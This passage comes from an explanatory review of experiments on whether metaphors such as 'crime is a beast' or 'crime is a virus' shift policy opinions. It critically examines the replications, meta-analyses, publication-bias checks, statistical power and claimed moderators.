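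Their choice of model raises a bigger question. They began with about 14 terms, including age, sex, education, party, reading time and the interaction of each with the metaphor. They then used stepwise selection, in which an algorithm adds and removes terms to find the combination with the best AIC, a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. This can help because party and age have large effects on opinions about crime, and accounting for them makes a small effect of the metaphor easier to see. But ordinary p-values are calculated as if the researcher had chosen the model before looking at the data, so they tend to be too small after a search through many models.

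With the new coding, whether the metaphor's effect is statistically significant depends on the analysis. The selected model for the combined data gives p = 0.041 for the metaphor. A simple comparison of 34.0% with 29.6% gives p = 0.16, and comparing beast with virus within each experiment before combining the results gives about 0.11.

The selected model also includes an interaction between the metaphor and sex, so the significant coefficient for the metaphor applies only to the reference group, which the labels in the published table imply is women. This coefficient is −0.474, meaning that women who read "virus" were less likely to choose enforcement. For men, the interaction adds 0.478, which cancels the effect almost exactly. The p-value of 0.041 therefore doesn't test the metaphor's average effect. The results also aren't evidence that metaphors work only on women, because the interaction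 isn't significant.

The same thing happened with the old coding, where the algorithm kept an interaction with age. The reported coefficient of 0.958 in the wrong direction seems to describe a participant aged zero. At the participants' average age of about 33, the model gives roughly 0.27, which agrees with the raw counts. Each analysis also included different terms, so the coefficients measure different quantities across models. For the Amsterdam data alone, the new-coding model included an interaction with reading time instead of one with sex.

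### Was "problem" a fair baseline?

Steen and colleagues expected readers of "Crime is a problem" to fall between the other two groups, since the word favours neither enforcement nor reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that nobody could know this in advance. If "problem" readers answered like "beast" readers, the beast metaphor might have had no effect, or "problem" might itself push people towards enforcement by the same amount. They also cited their ratings, in which "problem" made crime sound about 20 points less severe than either metaphor.

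Both objections matter less because the three groups in Experiment 4 were within about three points of each other, which left no difference for a bad control to distort. The milder word could have lowered support for enforcement by as much as the missing metaphor raised it, but that would be a coincidence. The null result for beast against virus doesn't involve the control. However, the control's 56% comes from the old coding, so it is open to the same doubt about neighbourhood watches as the other results in these experiments.

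### A fresh test with two options

The most useful part of the 2015 reply is an experiment that leaves out the disputed option. Another 521 people read about the beast or the virus, then chose between street patrols, which people had consistently rated as a clear case of enforcement, and education reform, which they had consistently rated as a clear case of reform. Among beast readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of virus readers.

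Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported this as significant (p = 0.039). They found that 54.4% of people chose the policy that matched the metaphor they had read, and compared that with 50%. But without any effect of metaphor, 50% would be expected only if the groups were the same size or the options equally popular. Patrols were more popular than education in both groups, and the percentages imply that more people had read "beast" than "virus", so slightly more than half of choices would match even if the metaphor did nothing. Comparing the two groups directly gives p = 0.08.

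The result is still evidence for an effect, because the gap of nearly eight points is in the predicted direction, the coding is unambiguous, and the sample is new. But it is also compatible with a gap of zero or of 16 points. In the same experiment, 71% of Republicans chose patrols, compared with 61% of Independents and 49% of Democrats. The 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats was almost three times the gap between the metaphors.

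### Adding more metaphors

One word may be too little to sway many people, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that writers often extend and repeat a metaphor. In *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015), Gudrun Reijnierse, one of the Amsterdam group, and three colleagues tested whether extending a metaphor makes it more persuasive. They wrote a short news report in which Addison's mayor talks about crime, and used metaphors in zero to four sentences of the mayor's statement. One experiment used virus metaphors with 354 people, and the other used beast metaphors with 361.

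They also removed the problem with the answer options. Participants rated the effectiveness of eight policies on a seven-point scale. Four were enforcement policies and four were reform policies, and none was a neighbourhood watch. *The value of deliberate metaphor* (Reijnierse, 2017), the dissertation that includes the study, describes a pre-test in which 49 people confirmed that the two sets were distinct.

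The virus metaphors did not make reform look more effective. The average rating was 5.25 with no metaphors and 5.52 with four, and the differences among the five versions were well within chance (p = 0.35). The beast metaphors came closer to making enforcement look more effective, with average ratings of 4.69 with none and 5.13 with three or four, but the overall test was again not significant (p = 0.14, or 0.07 after accounting for party). Some differences between individual versions were significant at first, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

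Reijnierse and colleagues also reported a trend in the virus experiment for enforcement to seem less effective the more metaphors people read. The averages don't support that description, because they rose, fell and rose again as the number of metaphorical sentences went from zero to four (4.57, 4.94, 4.97, 4.50 and 4.77). The beast experiment is a reasonable hint that several metaphors can have an effect when one doesn't, but the researchers had planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a small one. The two experiments can't be compared with each other, because crime in Addison had been rising for ten years in the virus report and for one year in the beast report.

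Thibodeau later reanalysed the data from the Amsterdam group's studies and reported that they did contain framing effects. The reanalysis did not support the idea, favoured by the Amsterdam group, that people remember an extended metaphor better. Steen and colleagues had found better memory with supporting phrases in only two of their four experiments, and it had made no difference to people's choice of policy. Like the recoding, the reanalysis used answers that were already public, so its findings are hypotheses to test in a new sample.

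### The German replication

The German study by Christmann and Göhring repeats the original open question most closely. They translated the 2011 report, including its matching verbs, and asked students and graduates what Addison should do. They described the outcome as a successful replication, but that claim is stronger than their counts support.

| | Reform | Enforcement | Evenly mixed | Total |
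|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beast | 25 | 19 | 13 | 57 |
| Virus | 31 | 10 | 17 | 58 |

If we drop the mixed answers, as they did, 43% of the beast group and 24% of the virus group proposed enforcement. This 19-point gap is as large as the original, but it comes from 85 people and was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.034). On the usual two-tailed test, p is about 0.07. Splitting the mixed answers equally, as in the original procedure, reduces the gap to 13 points and raises p to about 0.16.

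Christmann and Göhring dropped the mixed answers because there were so many that dividing them between the categories would have blurred the contrast. That worry is sensible, but a metaphor that leads people to mix enforcement with reform has a weaker influence than one that makes them choose, and dropping the mixed answers hides that weakness. A one-tailed test is defensible when the prediction is as clear as it was here, but together with the dropped answers it turns an inconclusive result into a significant one.

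The sample was also small. Christmann and Göhring calculated that they needed 88 people to detect an effect of w = 0.3, nearly twice the size of the effect in the original experiments. They argued, mistakenly, that very large samples can make "purely coincidental differences" significant. A larger sample doesn't make false positives more likely, although it does make trivially small real effects easier to detect. If the true effect was as large as in 2011, their study had less than a 50% chance of detecting it.

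Two other features make the comparison with the original less direct. First, about half of the participants read a simile, "crime is like a virus", instead of a metaphor. The predicted difference was significant on a one-tailed test among those who read the metaphor and absent among those who read the simile, though the type of figure had no overall effect on answers. Second, "beast" is an unusual metaphor for crime in German. In a follow-up, 30 students found the virus metaphor more common and more apt, so Christmann and Göhring suggested that the virus metaphor may have influenced people while the beast metaphor did not. They noted that only a study with a neutral version could test this.

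FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications with an entry for the 2011 paper by Thibodeau and Boroditsky. The entry lists only the German replication and marks it "successful", with a note that the outcome was taken from the abstract. The abstract does not mention the one-tailed test or the dropped answers. The entry also omits the Amsterdam experiments, which addressed the 2013 paper, and any later direct replication. Someone who read only this entry would conclude that the finding had been tested once and had held up.

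### A shrinking gap

Apart from the issue of the old coding, the effect Thibodeau and Boroditsky found shrank over time. The gap between people who read the beast version and those who read the virus version was 17 or 18 percentage points in the three successful experiments of 2011, about 11 points across those of 2013, and nearly 8 points in the two-option test of 2015. It was 4.5 points in the combined five-option data with the new coding. Cohen's w fell from 0.16–0.18 to about 0.05.

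The studies used different tasks, which may explain part of the decline. People who propose a remedy themselves could be easier to influence than people who choose from a list. But one of the 18-point gaps appeared when people chose from a list of four topics, so question format can't explain the whole decline.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky attributed the changes in their results to public opinion. Between the two sets of five-option experiments, the share choosing economic welfare fell from 32% to 21%, and the share choosing neighbourhood watches rose from 16% to 26%. A change in opinion could explain why particular options gained or lost support, but it doesn't obviously explain why the metaphor would have less influence on the choice between patrols and education.

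Another possible cause is that some participants had seen the experiment before. Researchers had run versions of it on Mechanical Turk several times, and people who recognise a study may respond differently. In 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky excluded anyone who reported taking part in a similar study. The Amsterdam group reported excluding only people from its own earlier experiments, so some of its American participants may already have read about Addison.

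Chance could also explain the decline if the early gaps were overestimates. In the 2011 experiment in which people chose a topic to investigate, there were only 178 participants, so a gap had to be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap was eight points, that experiment could have reached significance only by overestimating it. Researchers and journals favor significant results, so the first published estimates of a small effect tend to be too large, and later, larger studies tend to find smaller effects. This explanation doesn't require that public opinion changed or that anyone acted improperly. It also fits the party results. In the larger samples of 2013 and 2015, the gap between Republicans and Democrats stayed between 22 and 24 points while the metaphor gap fell.

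## How large is the effect when all the studies are pooled?

An experiment with a few hundred readers can't reliably detect a gap of four percentage points, but dozens of experiments together might. Brugman and colleagues pooled 91 experiments on metaphor in politics, with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphor frames shifted people in the direction the metaphor implied, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). If half of those who read a literal text supported a policy, a shift of that size would put support at about 54% among those who read the metaphor.

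Pooling of this kind, known as meta-analysis, takes a weighted average of the results of separate studies. The simplest version assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance, so a study of 1,000 people counts ten times as much as a study of 100. Brugman and colleagues had studies of many metaphors and many political issues, so they used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect also varies from study to study. Each study's weight is then:

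weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the variance that chance alone gives the study's result, and τ² is the variance of the true effects, which researchers estimate from how much more the results vary than chance would produce. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1, the study of 1,000 people would count only about 3.6 times as much as the study of 100. The average then estimates the average effect across studies of this general kind, but small studies have more influence on it than they would if weighted by size alone, so if they overestimate the effect, the average will also be too high.

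### What the 91 experiments measured

The experiments came from journal articles, dissertations, conference papers and one book chapter published between 2000 and 2017, and about two-thirds took place in the United States. Brugman and colleagues counted an effect as positive if people responded the way the metaphor implied. For example, a news story that treats an election as a military campaign should make readers think worse of the news, so a worse opinion counted as a positive effect. The table gives the average d, with the number of studies in parentheses.

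| Outcome | All metaphor frames | Metaphorical words | Metaphorical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.11 (91) | 0.04 (55) | 0.22 (36) |
| Beliefs | 0.29 (23) | 0.27 (16) | 0.33 (7) |
| Attitudes | 0.10 (79) | 0.03 (44) | 0.20 (35) |
| Intentions | Not significant (10) | Not significant (5) | Not significant (5) |

The crime experiments measured preferences between policies, which count as "attitudes". The figure closest to the beast-and-virus question is therefore the 0.03 for metaphorical words and attitudes (interval 0.00 to 0.06), a shift of about one percentage point.

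Metaphorical words had a much larger average effect on "beliefs", which include how threatening a problem seems and who is to blame for it, but the estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.11. Sixteen studies of average size would give a standard error of less than 0.03 if they all had the same true effect, so the results must have differed greatly from one another. It is still plausible that a metaphor changes how bad a problem seems more easily than what people want done about it. The severity ratings for "beast", "virus" and "problem" are consistent with this.

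Only ten of the 91 studies measured intentions, such as whether someone plans to vote, and none measured what people actually did. Brugman and colleagues could not distinguish the average effect on intentions from zero, but ten studies are too few to show that there is none. They report the average as 0.10, though their interval of −0.02 to 0.27 is centred on about 0.13.

### Why the famous experiment is missing

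Brugman and colleagues included only experiments with a non-metaphorical version of the message, and they name the 2011 crime paper as one they excluded for lacking it. The 2013 experiments also lacked such a version, but the four Amsterdam experiments had one and were included. The average therefore includes the best-known failures to find an effect but not the best-known positive results. Christian Burgers was an author of both the Amsterdam study and the meta-analysis.

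The rule is still reasonable, because the meta-analysis compares metaphor with literal language, and an experiment that compares one metaphor with another can't contribute to that. But the pooled figure therefore doesn't estimate the gap between "beast" and "virus". If "beast" moved readers 0.04 towards enforcement and "virus" moved them 0.04 towards reform, the two groups would be 0.08 apart, so an experiment that compares opposing metaphors can find up to about twice the effect of either one. Even doubled, the pooled figure for words would mean a gap of about three percentage points, compared with 17 or 18 in the successful experiments of 2011.

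### Are concepts stronger than words?

Metaphorical concepts had more than five times the average effect of metaphorical words, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Brugman and colleagues suggest that this is because experiments on metaphorical words change only a few expressions, whereas a metaphorical concept organises the whole message around the comparison.

Another explanation is that the messages contained different information. A newspaper can call a campaign a "battle" without changing anything else, but an article built around the idea of a battle has to report on tactics, polls and attacks, and may leave out what the candidates propose. Readers who become more cynical after such an article may be responding to what they learned about politicians. An experimenter would have to hold the reported facts constant to separate the two explanations.

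The way Brugman and colleagues identified metaphorical concepts adds to this doubt. They looked up the name the original researchers gave a frame and counted the frame as metaphorical if that name had a more concrete basic meaning than the topic. By this rule, "game frame", "conflict frame" and "view frame" are metaphorical, while "ethical frame" and "issue frame" are not. A story about two parties disagreeing over a budget could therefore count as a metaphor of physical combat because a researcher had labelled it a conflict frame, even if no reader thought of a fight. The effect of 0.22 is good evidence that such stories affect people, but weaker evidence that metaphor is the reason.

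### Signs of publication bias

Publication bias, the preference for publishing significant results, may have inflated the first crime findings, and it can also inflate a pooled average. The average study in this meta-analysis had 382 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, an effect is significant only if d is at least 0.20, five times the pooled effect of metaphorical words.

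Brugman and colleagues looked for this bias in several ways, and their checks seem to disagree.

Two tests, Egger's regression and a rank correlation, check whether smaller studies report larger effects, as we would expect if small studies are published mainly when they find something. Both tests were clearly positive. Egger's regression gave a coefficient of 1.26, which in the usual form of the test means that a study of 100 people would tend to report a d about 0.17 higher than a study of 1,000, a difference larger than the pooled effect.

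Trim and fill gave a more reassuring result. The method plots each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the plot should be roughly symmetrical, with small studies scattered widely on both sides of the average. The method estimates how many studies are missing from the low side, adds invented ones in their place, and recalculates the average. Here it added only one study, and the average stayed at 0.11.

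Both results can be right. Trim and fill assumes that the missing studies had the lowest results, but journals may reject any result that falls short of significance. The method also works poorly when true effects vary a lot. Egger's regression can mislead because small studies can have larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. For instance, a team testing 80 students in a laboratory may write a stronger message than a team running an online survey.

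The last check was a p-curve analysis, which examines how the p-values of only the significant results are distributed. If no effect existed, a p-value of 0.04 would be as likely as one of 0.01. A real effect produces more very low values, while tweaking an analysis until it reaches significance tends to produce values just below 0.05. Brugman and colleagues found a strong excess of very low values and concluded there was no evidence of such tweaking.

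Statisticians now disagree about how much one can conclude from a p-curve. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, note that the test's null hypothesis is that every study has an effect of exactly zero, so rejecting it shows only that at least one study has a real effect. In the papers they reviewed, 84% of p-curve analyses found "evidential value". They also found that adding stronger evidence can weaken the verdict, and they recommend against using the tests at all. Uri Simonsohn, who helped invent the method, accepts that it has these faults but argues that they rarely matter. In the simulations he reports in *P-curve works in practice* (2025), slightly strengthening every result weakened the verdict in fewer than 3% of cases.

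The outcome of this dispute makes little difference for metaphor framing. Simonsohn himself describes the p-curve as a way to rule out selective reporting as the sole explanation for a set of significant results. A literature can pass that test and still overstate its average effect several times over. The p-curve is therefore evidence that some metaphor frames have some effect, but it does not address the concern raised by Egger's regression.

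The most informative check may be to compare the studies published in journals with the rest. The 68 journal studies had an average effect of 0.13, and the 23 others had an average of 0.05, with an interval that included zero. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and the two sets may have tested different kinds of frame. But the studies outside journals were also smaller, with about 270 participants on average compared with 420. If small studies had larger effects simply because of how researchers ran them, the studies outside journals should have shown the larger effects. Selection by journals fits both the larger effects in small studies and the smaller effects outside journals. Brugman and colleagues accept that the true effect could be smaller than their estimate.

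Newer methods try to estimate what the average would be without publication bias. A selection model estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published, and weights the published results accordingly. PET-PEESE extends the trend in Egger's regression to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. *Z-Curve Plot* (Bartoš and Schimmack, 2025) proposes a way to choose among such methods by plotting the test statistics each one predicts over those the studies reported. Brugman and colleagues used none of these methods, but they put their effect sizes online, so others could apply them. Correction matters most for metaphorical words, because their average effect is only 0.04 and even a modest bias could account for all of it.

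### Other reviews of the evidence

Earlier meta-analyses gave slightly larger estimates. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, pooled comparisons of metaphorical with literal messages on any topic and found a correlation (r) of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change (d of about 0.14). Van Stee (2018) pooled studies from 2001 to 2015 and found a correlation of 0.09 (d of about 0.18). Both looked at metaphor in words, so they should be compared with the 0.04 that Brugman and colleagues found for words in politics. Brugman's team suggests that political language is already so full of metaphors that readers barely notice one more.

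For a table with two groups and two answers, Cohen's w equals the correlation without its sign, so these results can be compared directly with those of the crime studies. The w of about 0.05 in the combined 2015 data is much closer than the earlier figures to what one would expect from the meta-analyses.

Sopory and Dillard also reported a much larger correlation, 0.42, for a single metaphor that was novel, had a familiar subject and came early in the message. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.9, which is a large effect. But each added condition leaves fewer studies to average, and researchers who search for the best combination will tend to find one whose effect was inflated by chance. The one-word crime report meets most of the conditions, but its effect was always less than half that size. It has a single metaphor in its opening sentence and a familiar subject, though neither version's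 metaphor is especially new.

*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (Boeynaems et al., 2017) reviewed 109 studies from two traditions. Critical discourse analysts, who infer a metaphor's influence mainly from the text and its political setting, typically reported strong effects in line with the metaphor. Researchers who measured readers' responses reported such effects less often. Part of the reason may be that the analysts studied metaphors that were more negative, more extreme and more often from real politics. An experiment about an invented city may miss effects that a real campaign can have. But analysts who don't measure readers' responses can't tell when a metaphor has failed to influence them.

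Framing in general appears to have larger effects than metaphor does. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on different types of political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. Larger effects are unsurprising because many of these frames, like metaphorical concepts, change what a message emphasises or argues. The effects were small when people met competing frames, as they usually do in politics, and the effects on behaviour were negligible. The metaphor experiments did not measure behaviour, so this result is the best available guide to how metaphors would affect it, and it suggests they would change it little.

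No newer meta-analysis of metaphor framing seems to have replaced the one from 2019. Flusberg and colleagues reviewed framing research in 2024 and called linguistic framing "powerful", while stressing that its effects are not inevitable, but they did not calculate a new pooled estimate. Recent meta-analyses of related subjects show that effects depend heavily on the kind of wording. *Message effects on psychological reactance* pools studies from 2005 to 2024 on the resentment people feel when a message seems to limit their freedom. Controlling language increased this resentment (r = 0.20), while describing a choice in terms of gains or losses made no detectable difference to people's anger.

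### How much do the effects vary?

An average of 0.11 could mean that nearly every metaphor has a small effect, or that some work well and others backfire. To find out, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed the same 91 studies in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new, similar study is likely to fall. A confidence interval gives only the plausible range for the average, and it can be narrow even when individual effects vary widely.

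The average effect was a correlation of 0.070, with a confidence interval from 0.047 to 0.094. The prediction interval ran from −0.119 to 0.254, or about −0.24 to 0.53 in units of d. If the true effects follow a bell curve, this range implies that nearly a quarter of metaphor frames like these push people in the opposite direction from the intended one. Some of the spread must come from pooling metaphorical words with metaphorical concepts, so the range for either kind alone could be narrower.

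Metaphor is typical in this respect. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour, across 1,149 studies. The median correlation was 0.10, and in 28 of the 30 cases the prediction interval included effects in both directions. Metaphor made about as much difference as telling a story (0.067) and more than choosing between gains and losses (0.016). These correlations measure the difference between two versions of a message, so they can be small even when both versions are highly effective.

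O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether effects that are small on average are larger under the right conditions, as researchers often say. They did this for the 15 choices with enough data. Even when they picked the most favourable single condition for each, the correlation rose by a median of only 0.06, and 13 of the 15 prediction intervals still included zero. They allow that subtler conditions, which nobody has yet coded, might produce larger effects.

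### How many people would a study need?

For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, a comparison of two group averages needs about this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. A d of 0.22 requires about 320 people per group, 0.11 about 1,300, and 0.04 about 9,800. A single adequate test of the average metaphorical-words frame would need nearly 20,000 people in its two groups, almost as many as took part in all 55 experiments on such frames.

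The crime studies mostly reported percentages, for which the formula is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing enforcement in the two groups. The table applies it to the gaps that Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported.

| Data | Enforcement, beast and virus | Needed per group | Actual number per group, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Experiment 1 | 74% and 56% | 106 | 230 |
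| 2013, three experiments combined | 42% and 31% | 300 | 470 |
| 2015, patrols or education | 61.0% and 53.4% | 660 | 260 |
| 2015, five options with new coding | 34.0% and 29.6% | 1,750 | 440 |

The early studies seem to have had more than enough participants, but only if the gaps they found were accurate. A study with 106 people per group, sized to detect the 18-point gap found in 2011, would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the gap of nearly eight points found in 2015. The 2015 experiment itself had only about a 40% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

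The failed replications also can't rule out a very small effect. In the largest Amsterdam experiment, about 340 people read each of the three words. If the true difference between "beast" and "problem" were a d of 0.04, the experiment would have had about an 8% chance of detecting it, barely more than the 5% chance of a false positive if the word had no effect.

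## When do metaphors change judgments, and how well supported are the conditions?

Many researchers explain the mixed record by saying that metaphors work only under certain conditions, such as when a metaphor runs through the whole text or reaches readers without firm political views. This is plausible, because the pooled effects vary more than chance would produce. But variation alone doesn't show which condition matters, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found in pooled tests that even the most favourable conditions usually add little.

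### What it takes to show that a condition matters

Showing that a metaphor affects one party more than another requires testing the difference between the two effects. Suppose that the beast metaphor raises support for more police by 10 percentage points among Democrats and 4 points among Republicans, each with a standard error of 4 points. The effect is significant for Democrats (p = 0.01) but not for Republicans (p = 0.32). The difference between the effects is 6 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.29. The data therefore give little reason to think that the parties differ, even though only one effect is significant.

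Such a split is common even when the metaphor has the same effect on both groups. If a study has a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each group, then half of the time the result will be significant in only one group. With an 80% chance in each group, this still happens 32% of the time.

An interaction test avoids the mistake by comparing the two effects directly, but it needs far more people. A new study would need about 600 people to detect the 11-point gap that Thibodeau and Boroditsky found in 2013. If the gap were 11 points for half the readers and zero for the other half, the study would need about 2,400 people to show that the halves differed. If the gaps were 14 and 8 points instead, it would need about 8,000.

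The researcher also needs to name the condition in advance, because testing ten irrelevant conditions at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one false moderator.

### Longer metaphors

A writer can extend a metaphor through the text or into the answers that readers choose from. The evidence that extending it through the text changes judgments is weak. In *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)*, additional beast metaphors gave a hint of an effect and additional virus metaphors gave none.

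The evidence for extending the metaphor into the answers is better. In *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare used ten issues, including crime, housing and a mistake at a medical clinic. They had 99 people match the two metaphors for each issue to two possible answers, and 81% of the matches were as the researchers intended. Another 988 people read about all ten issues and chose an answer to each. Some answers were plain, and others continued the matching metaphor, so the city would "treat" crime by reforming education or "attack" it with street patrols. A third set swapped the verbs, so the city would attack crime through education or treat it with patrols.

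People chose the answer that fitted the metaphor 54.9% of the time when the answers continued it, 51.3% when the answers were plain and 50.1% when the verbs were swapped. A metaphor with no influence would give 50%. The interaction test was significant (p = 0.02), as was the direct comparison between answers that continued the metaphor and plain answers (p = 0.006). Extending the metaphor into the answers is therefore one of the better-supported conditions.

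However, an ordinary metaphor frame did very little in this study. The 51.3% figure for plain answers, based on about 2,200 choices, isn't significantly different from 50% (p ≈ 0.2). Thibodeau and colleagues report a significant effect of the frames on plain answers (p = 0.001), but their test also includes differences between the metaphors and a version of the text without a metaphor. Most of the significance seems to come from those differences, which aren't evidence that people followed the metaphor.

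The extension may also work partly by repeating familiar vocabulary. Someone who has just read "virus" may prefer an answer with "treat" in it, whatever the treatment is. If the idea and the matching verb each add a fixed amount, each would add about two and a half points, based on the three percentages, so about half of the effect would come from the verb. A matching verb can change what people pick from a list without changing what they want done about crime.

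Thibodeau and colleagues also found a larger effect, 58.9%, for the five issues where the added words fitted one metaphor much better than the other. Their test of the interaction (p = 0.04) compares only five issues with five others, and they report splitting the issues this way after noticing an oddity in their check of the wording. One of the five, which presented a scientist as either climbing a mountain or solving a puzzle, reached 72%, while the other four averaged about 56%.

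A later experiment reported by Flusberg and colleagues supports the main finding. People read about several issues, such as American politicians either fighting a battle or playing political theatre, and chose between two remedies for each. The remedy that fit the metaphor had a 13.4% advantage when the remedies continued the metaphor and a 7.8% advantage when they didn't, a significant difference. Some of the same researchers ran both studies, so a test by another team would be useful.

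### New and fitting metaphors

A metaphor is apt if what people know about the source clearly fits the target. Flusberg and colleagues argue that metaphors work best when they are apt and the source is familiar.

Researchers can measure aptness independently by asking people to match metaphors to answers, but a good match doesn't guarantee an effect, because people can see which answer a metaphor suggests without agreeing with it. In the ten-issue study, people made the intended match 81% of the time, but readers given plain answers chose the fitting one 51.3% of the time. In the 2013 crime experiments, the gap was 47 points when people matched policies to the metaphors and 11 points when they chose policies themselves.

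The main evidence that novelty matters is Sopory and Dillard's pooled correlation of 0.42, but that estimate doesn't separate novelty's effect from those of other conditions. Striking language can also backfire. In one study that Flusberg and colleagues review, an anti-immigration message with violent and dehumanising metaphors, such as describing immigrants as a swarming plague, made attitudes more favourable to immigration.

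### Does the reader have to notice?

Gerard Steen, who led the Amsterdam experiments, developed deliberate metaphor theory, which distinguishes metaphors that writers intend as metaphors from those that are just the usual words for something. A writer who spends a paragraph comparing crime to a wild animal wants readers to think about animals, while someone who says that prices "rose" isn't asking anyone to think about height. On this theory, a metaphor is more likely to influence reasoning if it draws attention to the comparison. Thibodeau and Boroditsky hold instead that metaphors can work covertly.

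The crime studies don't settle the question. The 2013 memory test was too imprecise, and the German replication is only weak evidence against Steen's theory. Under that theory, "crime is like a virus" should work at least as well as "crime is a virus", because a simile makes the comparison explicit. Only the metaphor had a significant effect, on a one-tailed test, but each group was small and the evidence is again only that one result was significant and the other wasn't.

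Studies of other kinds of framing have found opposite results on whether the readers affected by the wording cite it as an influence. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a news report presented either the accuser or the accused in a sexual-assault case as a victim. The framing had a significant effect only on readers who cited this language as an influence. In another experiment, people read that Christians are just as likely as Muslims to commit terrorist acts. This sentence made Muslims seem more likely to be terrorists than the reverse wording did, but only among readers who did not cite it as important to their answer.

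Neither pattern shows how noticing a metaphor changes its effect, because the researchers didn't control who noticed it. People may cite a phrase because it persuaded them, or remember it because they were reading carefully. A better experiment would be to point out the metaphor to a random half of the readers and compare its effect in the two halves.

### Political party

The evidence is too weak to show that the crime metaphor affected only Democrats and Independents, as Flusberg and colleagues write. They say Republicans supported enforcement regardless of the metaphor because they have stronger views on crime. But the three framing experiments that Thibodeau and Boroditsky published in 2013 included only 155 Republicans among 939 people, so the margin of error on the gap between Republicans who read the beast metaphor and those who read the virus metaphor is about 16 points. Even if these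 Republicans had shown no gap, the result would have been compatible with the 11-point gap in the whole sample. Showing that Republicans lacked an 11-point gap present among other readers would have taken about 4,300 people with the same mix of parties.

The explanation also fits the data poorly. Only 55% of the Republicans in those experiments chose an enforcement policy, which left plenty of room for a metaphor to raise or lower that share. Individual Republicans may still have held firm views on either side, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not measure how firm people's views were.

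### The reader's motives and knowledge

Researchers can learn more about a condition when they create it themselves, as Landau, Sullivan and Greenberg (2009) did with a motive. They made some participants more concerned about contamination of their own bodies, then described the United States either as a body or in literal terms. This concern led to harsher attitudes to immigration when the country was described as a body than when it was described literally. The design is much stronger than a comparison of existing groups, because the theory predicts a specific combination of motive and metaphor. But detecting an interaction takes such a large sample that the finding needs a large direct replication.

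Interest in the source of a metaphor may matter in a different way. In an experiment that Flusberg and colleagues review, college students heard either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory senior thesis, in a message that included either a sports metaphor or a literal sentence. When the message used the metaphor, the strength of the arguments affected only students who liked sports. The metaphor seems to have made them listen more closely, which would make a strong case more persuasive and a weak one less so.

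The evidence on how knowledge changes framing effects is mixed. Flusberg and colleagues report that people who know more about an issue tend to respond more to how news stories frame it, provided they don't already hold strong opinions. But knowledge can also remove a framing effect. People who knew little about basketball valued a player more if he "made 60%" of his free throws than if he "missed 40%". Fans knew that 60% is poor and gave similar ratings under both descriptions.

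### War and approaching disaster

Researchers have tested metaphors for climate change as well as crime. In 2017, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau found that describing a "war" against climate change increased people's sense of risk and urgency in three large samples. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, asked whether war metaphors appeal to conservatives in particular. Their 126 participants, half liberal Democrats and half conservative Republicans, answered questions about fear and climate policy before and after reading a short article with or without war metaphors.

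The two articles differed in more than metaphor. The war version also had more exclamation marks, a deadline of 2025 and an extra sentence about keeping the enemy away. Even if we ignore these differences, the evidence that the war version increased fear is weak.

| Article | Fear before | Fear after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 11.70 | 13.60 | +1.90 | 0.01 |
| Literal | 11.98 | 12.76 | +0.78 | 0.21 |
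| Difference between the changes | | | 1.12 | about 0.25 |

Gaele and colleagues conclude that the war frame caused fear because fear rose significantly after the war article but not after the literal one. Testing this requires comparing the two changes directly. The difference between them, calculated from the paper's figures and shown in the last row of the table, is well within chance. The paper's comparison of fear scores after reading also found no significant difference between the articles (p = 0.41).

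The study's subtitle says that war metaphors "alarm Republicans". Fear rose significantly among Republicans after they read the war article (p = 0.02), but not among Democrats (p = 0.28). If the changes in fear varied about equally within each party, the p-value for the difference between the two parties' changes is about 0.35.

The evidence on policy attitudes is better, because Gaele and colleagues tested an interaction. After the war article, support for climate action rose about two points more among Democrats than among Republicans, on a scale from 7 to 42. Their model doesn't separately account for how each party changed after the literal article, but those changes were close to zero. But they had predicted that the metaphor would persuade both parties, and had chosen it because it seemed to suit conservatives. They had also predicted that people with aggressive personalities would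 respond more to talk of war, and found no sign of this. The subtitle describes Democrats as "more likely to act", but the study measured stated support, not behaviour.

*When do Metaphorical Frames Exhibit Psycholinguistic Effects?* (Stanojević, Tonković and Peti-Stantić, 2023) is a larger study of a subtler contrast, between saying that disaster is approaching us and saying that we are approaching disaster. Earlier research suggested that disaster would seem more urgent when it was the one approaching. The study tested both wordings on about 460 Americans and found no significant difference on any of six measures. Urgency averaged 4.46 out of 5 when disaster approached people and 4.35 when people approached disaster. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.07 to 0.29 points, rules out a large effect but not a small one. The study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting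 an effect of d = 0.1.

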